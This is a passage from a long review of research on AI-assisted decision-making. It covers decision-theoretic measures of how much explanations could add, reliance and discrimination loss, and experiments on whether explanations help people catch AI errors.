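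The choice of participants and errors also limits the results. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI, so the experimenters decided in advance where it would fail. This lets them include enough wrong advice to measure *F*, but it also lets them determine how hard the errors are to spot. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. A user's *d′* might be high when the AI makes easily spotted errors, such as mistaking beets for bacon, and near zero when its wrong answers look like its correct ones. Even with a real system, the errors are unrepresentative if researchers select them so that half of all advice is wrong, because users who see errors that often might become more suspicious than they would be at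 work.

Most of the studies also measured single encounters, and most used tasks with a definite right answer and a limited set of options. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often produces output with no single correct version, parts of which a user may accept, edit or discard. To calculate *H* and *F* for such output, someone must divide it into separate claims and decide which are true. It is not yet known whether discrimination scores from novices facing errors selected by researchers can predict how well a system's actual users will catch the errors it makes in practice.

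## How much an explanation could improve a decision

To interpret people's scores on a task, a researcher needs to know how well they could have done with the information on the screen. The people who judged hotel reviews with highlighted words had a *d′* of 0.23, which is low but could be close to the best possible if the reviews contain few clues about which ones are fake. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use a method from statistical decision theory to work this out. They calculate how much better an ideal reasoner in the user's place would do with a piece of information than without it.

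### The value of information

The researcher first has to specify the decision task:

- the actions *a* that the user can choose from
- the possible states of the world *s*, one of which is true but unknown when the user decides
- a utility *u*(*a*, *s*), which scores each action in each state
- a prior, the probability of each state before the user learns anything about the case

In Guo and colleagues' main example, a physician decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1, in either case. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the probability of disease is above ε.

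Without any information about individual patients, the ideal reasoner can only choose the action that is best on average and apply it to everyone. With a signal *V*, such as an X-ray, the reasoner works out the probability of disease for each patient and chooses accordingly. The two expected scores are

*R*₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ]

and the value of information is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*₀.

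In an imaginary group of 100 patients, 40 are ill and ε is 0.5. Doing no biopsies scores 0.5 on average and doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.4, so *R*₀ is the higher score, 0.5. Suppose 40 patients have suspicious X-rays, and 32 of them are ill, along with 8 of the other 60. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the suspicious group, earning 32 points for that group and 30 for the rest. The average is 0.62, which is 0.12 above *R*₀, so the value of information is 0.12. Even an ideal reasoner misses eight ill patients, because their X-rays do not look suspicious.

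Guo and colleagues estimated the same quantity from chest X-rays in hospital records, using blood tests for heart dysfunction as the true state. With ε at 0.5, the value of information was also about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline score.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the physician also receives a risk score from an AI system and a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray drove it. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs *X* and the prediction *Ŷ*. An explanation *Z* computed only from these two adds nothing to that reasoner's expected score:

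*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the true state, B cannot be worth more than A in any decision task. Adding the heat map cannot raise the value of the X-ray and the risk score, because someone with those two could compute it, and it cannot lower their value, because that person could ignore it. By the same argument, a reasoner who sees all of the model's inputs does not need its prediction.

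AI predictions are useful to real people, which is consistent with the proposition. The ideal reasoner already knows how every pattern in an X-ray relates to disease, which the model had to learn from thousands of past cases. Real users may overlook something in the image or not know what it implies. If they can see all the inputs, an explanation can help only by making up for these limits.

How an explanation helps depends on what limits the user's decision. A user who perceives the inputs poorly may find it easier to learn what a few highlighted features mean than to read the whole image. Another user may have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and can estimate whether the prediction is correct by checking whether the highlighted features fit those beliefs. But a user who knows nothing about how inputs or predictions relate to the outcome has nothing to check a heat map against, and needs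 direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the advice is correct.

These limits can be large. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Those who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time, while those who also saw hints about what to look for were right 63.8% of the time. The hints came from a language model trained to improve people's decisions. It worked from the same post the volunteers read, so an ideal reader would have gained nothing from the hints. Some of the improvement may have come from volunteers simply following the answer the hints implied, because 81% of the hints on AI-written posts pointed to signs of AI authorship.

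Proposition 1 does not apply if the user cannot see the inputs. If a loan officer sees only a recommendation to refuse, an explanation that cites an income of €300 a month gives the officer new information, and the officer may suspect a missing digit. If the officer has the application open, the explanation only draws attention to a figure already on the screen. Experimenters who hide the inputs can therefore make an explanation look more useful than it would be in a workplace where users can see them.

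Users may also have private information, as a physician does after examining the patient. The proposition still holds if *X* includes everything the user knows, but researchers can rarely record all of it, so a ceiling based only on the model's inputs may be too low. To address this, Guo and colleagues treat people's decisions without the explanation as a summary of what they know. If the ideal reasoner does better with those decisions and the model's inputs than with the inputs alone, the higher score becomes the ceiling. However, a yes-or-no decision is a very rough summary that omits anything the person noticed but did not act on.

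When people and AI draw on some of the same evidence, people may count it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's signal as independent of their own information even when the two overlap. Suppose a blood test raises the probability of disease from 50% to 67%, and the AI's warning is based on the same test. A doctor who counts the test twice will put the probability at 80%, and will operate unnecessarily if surgery is justified only above 75%. In this model, an informative AI can make a person's decisions worse, although more information never harms an ideal reasoner. An explanation that names the blood test as the basis for the warning might prevent the mistake.

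### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities for researchers to calculate in turn. *A* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

| Value | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*₀ | The most anyone could gain from the inputs, compared with knowing nothing about the case |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | The part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture |
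| Behavioural | Average score with the explanation − average score without it | The effect on real users |

*R*(*A*) is the score the ideal reasoner could get by knowing only what the person decided in each case.

Suppose a physician in the imaginary hospital orders 30 biopsies without an explanation, and 22 of those patients are ill. The score is 0.57, and an ideal reasoner who knew only these decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is 0.62 − 0.57 = 0.05. With a heat map, the physician orders 35 biopsies, and 27 of those patients are ill, which raises the score to 0.595. The behavioural value is therefore 0.595 − 0.57 = 0.025, half of the possible gain.

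The name "theoretic value of an explanation" is confusing because the number is the same for every explanation. It measures the possible gain from telling cases apart, and if that gain is very small, researchers should choose another task. Its baseline is complete ignorance, although a user with AI advice can often get much of the gain by following the advice. The human-complementary value is a better guide to what an explanation could add, as long as *A* comes from people who had already seen the advice.

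For the chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, similar patients and counterfactual patients, and calculated what the ideal reasoner could gain from each explanation alone. Similar and counterfactual patients carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations carried much less than the inputs. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, the same as the theoretic value, so the physicians' decisions alone were apparently almost useless to the ideal reasoner. But the researchers derived these decisions by applying a simple rule to radiology reports. No physician used the explanations, so the behavioural value could not be measured.

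Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already captured, and none changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. The experimenters could have anticipated this by running a small pilot without explanations.

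In the other, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, even though random highlights contain no information about the review, probably because people accepted more advice from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Behavioural value has the same weakness as final accuracy, because a merely persuasive explanation can increase it.

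A third demonstration was an audit to determine whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described features of the model's internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder. The available information stopped increasing after three features, while the behavioural value rose from zero with one feature to 0.04 with five. A language model stood in for the human auditor, so the result is weak evidence about how people would perform.

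*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with human participants, in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They saw six facts about each house, two of them under meaningless names such as "Feature X", so the AI could use information that people could not interpret. A new kind of explanation highlighted the features through which the prediction added most to what people already knew. With these highlights and SHAP values, the AI's help reduced people's average error by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88 for SHAP alone and 5.96 for no explanation. The highlights therefore added about one point, on a task designed to produce an improvement. With an AI that did not use the two disguised features, people who saw the highlights reduced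 their error by only 5.31 points.

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues applied the method to decisions about deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions contained only 30%, so they failed to use more than half of the information in the predictions.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

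*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much of the possible score people lose by following AI advice too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. It compares users with an ideal reasoner who must choose between the person's own first answer and the AI's, and it measures reliance by the switch rate.

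The method needs four scores. The baseline *R*₀ is now the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark *R* is the ideal reasoner's score when choosing case by case. *R*ᵐ is the ideal reasoner's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the user did, but free to choose the best cases. *B* is the user's actual score. Then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

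discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

The cautious and compliant loan officers from the previous section both got 75 of 100 applications right. They disagreed with the AI on 35 applications, and the AI was right on 20 of them. They would also have scored 75% by always following the AI. If the applications contained enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, the ideal reasoner would score 90%.

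| | Cautious officer | Compliant officer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when they disagree | 31% | 54% |
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Best accuracy at that level of reliance | 81% | 89% |
| Reliance loss | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The cautious officer would gain most from following the AI more often. The ideal reasoner follows the AI in 57% of disagreements, and the compliant officer follows it almost as often, but in the wrong cases. Telling the compliant officer how accurate the AI is overall would probably help little, while an explanation that exposed the AI's individual mistakes could help a great deal.

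When Guo and colleagues applied these measures to Lai and Tan's fake-review task, they found that the ideal reasoner could score only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI. People could add little to the AI's advice, so the task was a poor test of human-AI synergy. People accepted the smallest share of the advice when they saw no explanation, a larger share with random highlights, and the largest with real ones. Their accuracy rose in the same order, which fits the idea that the highlights were persuasive.

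Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, which Bansal and colleagues suspected was due to overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from poor discrimination.

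The third reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people commit to an answer first seems to have changed how often they followed the AI without helping them judge when to follow it.

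The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal reasoner can know. The main estimates in these reanalyses treated the experiment's data as the complete truth. If each text appears only once, the ideal reasoner then effectively knows the answer to every question, and any human will seem to discriminate badly. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative method, which makes the general pattern more credible than the exact figures.

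### What participants need to know

A benchmark is a fair standard only if participants had the information to reach it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments don't give participants this information. In their view, researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if an ideal reasoner could have worked out the best decision from what participants received.

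They illustrate this with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see details of 20 flights, an AI's prediction of whether each will be late, and the AI's "confidence". They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each late flight they book and each punctual one they turn down. People who also see LIME explanations follow more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the researchers don't tell participants how often flights are late, or whether the confidence score takes the prediction into account or only the flight's details. This last distinction makes no difference if the model always makes the same prediction from the same details. The objection about the score is stronger if it concerns the word "confidence", which participants could interpret in several ways.

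The outcome can also be a misleading standard for judging a single decision. A loan officer who follows advice that is 90% likely to be correct has decided well even if the advice turns out to be wrong, but a count of overreliance includes that decision as a mistake.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 (26%) had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to find the best answer. Only seven paid participants by the scoring rule the researchers later used to judge them. Participants who earn a flat fee, or who don't know how serious each kind of mistake is, may reasonably pursue a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

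These studies can still show the effects of an explanation if the researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the researchers cannot conclude from a low *d′* that people made poor use of their information.

One objection is that experimenters need not supply everything, because people bring their own knowledge. Hullman and colleagues reply that the experiment then also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They suggest recording people's own predictions first and including them in the benchmark. This is reasonable, but a prediction reveals only part of what an experienced loan officer knows, so the problem of private information returns.

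### Ground truth, utility and coarse data

All of these calculations require cases in which the true state is known. A bank can therefore estimate the value of information only from the loans it approved, which are not typical. The biopsy example has the same problem, because the physician does not learn the true state of patients who have no biopsy. Guo and colleagues could calculate a value only because the hospital records contained blood tests that showed the patients' true state.

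The result also depends heavily on the utility. In the imaginary hospital, 80% of patients with suspicious X-rays and 13% of the others are ill. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for everyone if ε is 0.1 and for nobody if ε is 0.9, so the X-rays are worth nothing in either case. They are worth 0.12 when ε is 0.5. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the value across a range of utilities and taking the lowest result. For X-rays like these, the lowest result is zero, which is correct but unhelpful. The range is more useful for comparing two signals, because one of them may be better at every threshold.

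Images and texts cause a further problem. No two X-rays are identical, so an ideal reasoner who learned from the raw data would memorise the outcome for each one. Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar cases and checking that the reasoner does about as well on cases held back from the calculation. But grouping discards detail, so a physician looking at the full image might beat the supposed upper limit. They acknowledge this and recommend also showing users the grouped data, though this would be ill-suited to testing a tool for reading X-rays.

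The estimate can also be too high. In the reanalysis of fake reviews, people's unaided decisions were worth about 0.1, which Guo and colleagues put at a fifth of the theoretic value. The theoretic value must then be near 0.5, the maximum for a two-choice task scored by accuracy, which implies that an ideal reader could spot almost every fake review. That may be true, but the estimate may also be too high because the reasoner had memorised more than the check detected.

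Even a correct estimate of the available information may not predict which aid will help people. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, taking the majority vote of a large group of annotators as the truth. Everyone received the verdict of one demographic group as advice. With only this advice, they were right 49.8% of the time. An ideal reasoner would have chosen the most informative aid, a direct prediction from the researchers' strongest model, but people who saw it were right only 48.2% of the time. Short descriptions of relevant cues that the advice had missed raised accuracy to 60.9%. Researchers do not yet know whether human-complementary value predicts which explanations will help people reject wrong advice on tasks not designed to produce that result.

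## How explanations affect the judgement of a single decision

Even an informative explanation does not help a user who ignores it or cannot use it. Someone who receives an answer with an explanation sees the answer, decides whether to check it, uses the explanation to check it, and then accepts or rejects it. Explanations can fail at each step for a different reason, and researchers have designed experiments that isolate most of these reasons.

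### Seeing the advice

Most experiments show the advice and the explanation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them one after the other. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or a short text from a language model. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

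| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy on the puzzles by almost 13 percentage points, but seeing the explanation did not raise it further. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. The explanations did not help students catch the AI's mistakes. On puzzles that the AI got wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. On puzzles that it got right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%.

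The rise in confidence was statistically significant but small. Some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group took a third look without an explanation. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the AI made plenty of mistakes for the students to find. The researchers told them it was about 76% accurate, while the published averages imply it was right on only about half of the puzzles.

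When the AI contradicted a student's first answer, the student switched 82% of the time if they had been least confident in that answer, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Users may therefore have largely decided whether to follow the advice before they reach the explanation.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found a similar gap between perception and ability when 200 people used a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but not how well people could predict its output. When the researchers made the program more random, people's predictions got worse, but the program did not seem less predictable to them.

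### Deciding whether to check

A user may decide that checking an AI's advice isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this effort against the risk of following wrong advice. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many explanations in earlier experiments didn't do this. For example, assessing a written argument for the answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

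Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit about 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a path drawn from the start to the exit it had chosen. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

| Comparison | Effect on acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Drawn path or answer only, in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares | No clear difference |
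| Drawn path or answer only, in mazes of 50 × 50 squares | Lower with the path |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") or drawn path | Higher with words, about the same as with the answer only |
| Path that turns blue after crossing a wall | None at all, among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

The researchers had expected the drawn path to help in the medium mazes too, and suggest that it didn't because these were not hard enough. The effect of the bonus can be explained by comparing the effort of checking with the money gained. If an AI errs on one maze in five, someone who catches and corrects every error gains on average 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Few people would trace a path through 2,500 squares for the lower amount.

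These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every mistake was visible in the path and everyone knows that paths cannot cross walls. The finding about written directions may apply more widely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations of their visual puzzles helped little because readers had to translate the words back into shapes and positions.

Users may also skip the check because they are reassured that the system gives reasons at all, and take this as a sign of competence whatever the reasons are. The best-known evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), whose data on law school questions Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In most earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept more advice looked helpful. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases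 on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge reviews of beer or books, or answer the law questions, and compared explanations with a display of the AI's answer and its confidence.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for instance, people got 89% right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% right when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and explanations from human experts did not solve this problem.

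Book reviews were an exception. Highlighting raised participants' accuracy by about five points on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied less on the AI after seeing it make some obvious mistakes.

People may have taken the explanations as a sign of competence, or they may have found the content persuasive, since the highlights presented evidence for only one answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, people followed less wrong advice when the AI also highlighted evidence for the other answer, which fits the second possibility. But in Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, random highlights raised accuracy almost as much as real ones even though they contained no argument, which fits the first. If any explanation signalled competence,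 however, the written directions for the mazes should have increased acceptance of wrong advice, and they did not. Explanations probably signal competence only to some users on some tasks.

Cohen and colleagues later reused the expert explanations of the law questions with a newer AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw the explanations accepted 68% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 63% for people who saw only its answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanations found the right answer 36% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. Groups of 20 are too small to overturn the 2020 result, but the results showed no sign that explanations made people less able to catch mistakes.

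### Checking the answer

A user who decides to check an AI's answer needs an explanation that makes checking possible. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In one of their examples, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia lets them verify the answer. In another, the question is whether a film review is positive, and highlighted praise is not enough to verify the answer because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that existing debts counted most against an applicant still cannot tell whether the applicant will repay.

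For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's verifiability more important than its faithfulness. A system might find an answer one way and justify it another, but a user who can check the justification does not need to know how the system found the answer. For example, a complete list of a large model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would be almost useless for checking one case.

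Helpful explanations have been compared to certificates in computer science, which make it easy to check the answer to a hard problem. For example, colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but a proposed colouring can be checked by looking at each connection once.

A justification can give excellent grounds for accepting an answer without helping anyone understand why it is true. A machine-checked mathematical proof is the extreme case. Its author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Readers do not need to be able to follow the argument, but they do need to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The loan officer, by contrast, may learn a lot about how the model works without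 being able to check its recommendation.

Checking an explanation can often confirm that advice is correct but not show that it is wrong. A theorem may be true even if the proof given for it is invalid, and a maze's exit may be reachable even if the suggested path crosses a wall. If the user rejects the advice, the problem remains unsolved unless it had only two possible answers.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier research. They classify the explanations in five of these cases as allowing verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

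This clean division is suspect because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. One of the five successes is a 2019 experiment with quiz questions by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it among the studies without human-AI synergy because the AI outperformed top players. The theory plausibly explains the failures, but the table is weak evidence for it. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how easy the same answers were to check.

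### Missing an error in plain view

An explanation can make a mistake harder to notice even when it contains the evidence of that mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model calculated its estimate by adding up an amount for each feature of the apartment. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the resulting estimate, which was the same for both groups.

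The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the amounts the model added stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who could not, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

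People who saw the amounts in a two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. As in Buçinca and colleagues' study with plates of food, being able to predict the system did not make people better at catching its errors. They also did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although most would have done better to accept its estimates unchanged.

The researchers suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. Their last two experiments support this. When people first estimated all the prices themselves, those who then saw the amounts corrected the model's errors better than similar participants had before. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the amounts essentially disappeared. The overload may have been worse than in ordinary use, because participants in the first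 two experiments had to guess the model's estimate of each price before giving their own. Even so, adding detail to an explanation may make users' judgements worse.

### Relying on one's own knowledge

Users can only check an explanation against something they already know. For a maze, one rule is enough. To judge whether an AI has estimated someone's income correctly, a user needs some idea of what people in different jobs earn. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used AI advice, to find out how such knowledge comes in. Half of them judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. The participants overruled the AI for three main reasons:

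- **They had a strong hunch about the answer.** One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because some drivers who haul private goods earn a lot.
- **They disagreed with the explanation.** Some thought, for example, that the AI should have given age more weight than education.
- **They saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.** The clearest sign was that it had been wrong about similar people.

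Participants with only a weak hunch studied the explanation more closely, and if they found no fault with it, they tended to accept the advice. This is risky because a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation.

Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same cases with AI advice. For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word contributed to the AI's prediction, calculated with LIME. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

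| Accuracy | No AI | Feature importance | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Feature importance seems to have interfered with people's own judgement. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". When a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the final answer was right in 13 of 31 cases with feature importance and 24 of 38 with examples.

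Most of the advantage of examples seems to have come from the true answers shown with them. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants still reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases if the AI had also misclassified both examples, but in only 9 of 33 if it had classified both correctly. In this small sample, the advice was always wrong when both examples were misclassified, but this happened with fewer than a third of the AI's errors.

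The study had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so examples may have outperformed feature importance without being better than no explanation at all. Thinking aloud probably made participants more attentive than usual, and most of them had considerable experience with machine learning.

### Highlights against examples

A larger experiment the next year had less favourable results for examples. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs using reference pictures. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. The AI was right on seven of the photographs. One group saw no explanation. The others saw the pixels that had influenced the AI (calculated with SHAP), the two most similar training photographs, or a combination of both.

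As before, RAIR measures how often people changed their answer to match correct advice, and RSR measures how often they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong. The values of *d′* and *c* are again rough estimates from group averages.

| | No explanation | Highlights | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
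| *d′* | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| *c* | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

People who saw examples, with or without highlights, accepted significantly more wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. They also accepted more correct advice than people who saw only highlights. In signal detection terms, examples mainly made people readier to accept advice. People who saw no explanation were best at telling correct advice from wrong advice, as measured by *d′*, and people who saw only highlights were worst. The result for highlights differs from that of Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose participants became slightly better at judging hotel reviews when they saw highlighted words. Casolin and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because a review was either genuine or fake, while a bird could belong to one of several species.

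In a second task, participants looked at new photographs and predicted which species the AI would suggest. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people who saw examples predicted correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights, even though they also accepted the AI's mistakes more often.

The labels on the examples probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Casolin and colleagues left them out so that examples would not contain more information than highlights. A novice therefore sees only two birds that resemble the one in the photograph, because the software selected them for their similarity. The resemblance makes the AI's suggestion look well founded but doesn't show that the AI has identified the species correctly. Chen and colleagues' participants saw the true answers, so they could tell when the AI had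 been wrong about similar cases.

Users do not need labels on examples they can recognise for themselves. This may be why participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment caught more mistakes when shown pictures of similar plates than when shown lists of ingredients. None of these studies compared the same examples with and without labels, which would test this directly.

### Bad explanations for good advice

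Explanations can also lead people to reject correct advice. A model may give the right diagnosis because of a mark at the edge of the scan, and a faithful explanation will then look absurd. A doctor who sees that explanation has a good reason to distrust the model in general, but would be wrong to reject this diagnosis. Fok and Weld point out that even a doctor who does not reject the diagnosis has to make it from scratch, so the advice saves no time.

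In Chen and colleagues' study, the AI and the participant's unaided answer were both right in 95 cases with feature-importance explanations. In six of these, the participant switched to a wrong answer, mostly after disagreeing with some detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. This happened in none of the 88 comparable cases with example-based explanations.

In an experiment published in 2024, Morrison and colleagues tested the effect of wrong explanations more directly. Participants identified birds with AI advice, and some explanations deliberately did not fit the picture. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which reviews this research, the wrong explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among people who knew little about birds. Casolin and colleagues report that examples were especially misleading when they conflicted with the AI's suggestion.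 They think participants may have used the accuracy of the examples to decide how far to trust the AI, instead of using the examples to check the suggestion. Bird experts, by contrast, were more easily misled when a wrong suggestion came with examples that matched it.

The AI in this experiment was much more accurate than many of the participants, so anything that made those participants follow its advice less often would have lowered their accuracy. The drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that wrong explanations made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

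*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also describes a later experiment in which people identified architectural styles using written explanations. Wrong explanations reduced participants' accuracy both during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. People may therefore learn false rules from an explanation and apply them to later cases.

### Tasks on which explanations have helped

Explanations helped most clearly in large mazes, where a drawn path showed the suggested route. Fewer people accepted wrong advice, and accuracy rose. Solving the maze alone was slow, but people could quickly follow the path and check whether it crossed a wall. Factual questions that a trusted text answers are similar, because finding the right sentence takes much longer than reading it.

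Cohen and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model also helped people answer law school questions. People who saw the explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers and found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong. The result fits the theory of verifiability, because a reader can check each step of such an explanation against the wording of the question. However, the researchers cannot tell how much of the benefit was due to the task, the model or the style of explanation.

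In all these tasks, the user could recognise a right answer but not easily find one, and the explanation pointed to the evidence. The other positive results came from the book reviews and the labelled examples, which helped people by showing them where the AI went wrong, either through feedback or through its record on similar cases.

Many of the decisions for which organisations want AI advice offer no such evidence. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used real data on people's incomes and on whether offenders would reoffend. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly change this ability. Predictions about reoffending, like those about loans, concern future events, and two people with identical records may behave differently. It remains an open question whether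 any explanation can help people catch mistakes in such predictions, or whether the AI's record on similar cases is the most useful information a designer can show them.

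## Explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from a separate calculation, such as LIME, or from the experimenters. A large language model, which generates text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, can give an answer and justify it. Users often get the justification without asking for it. A loan officer who used to see a chart of inputs may now read a paragraph that sounds like advice from a colleague.

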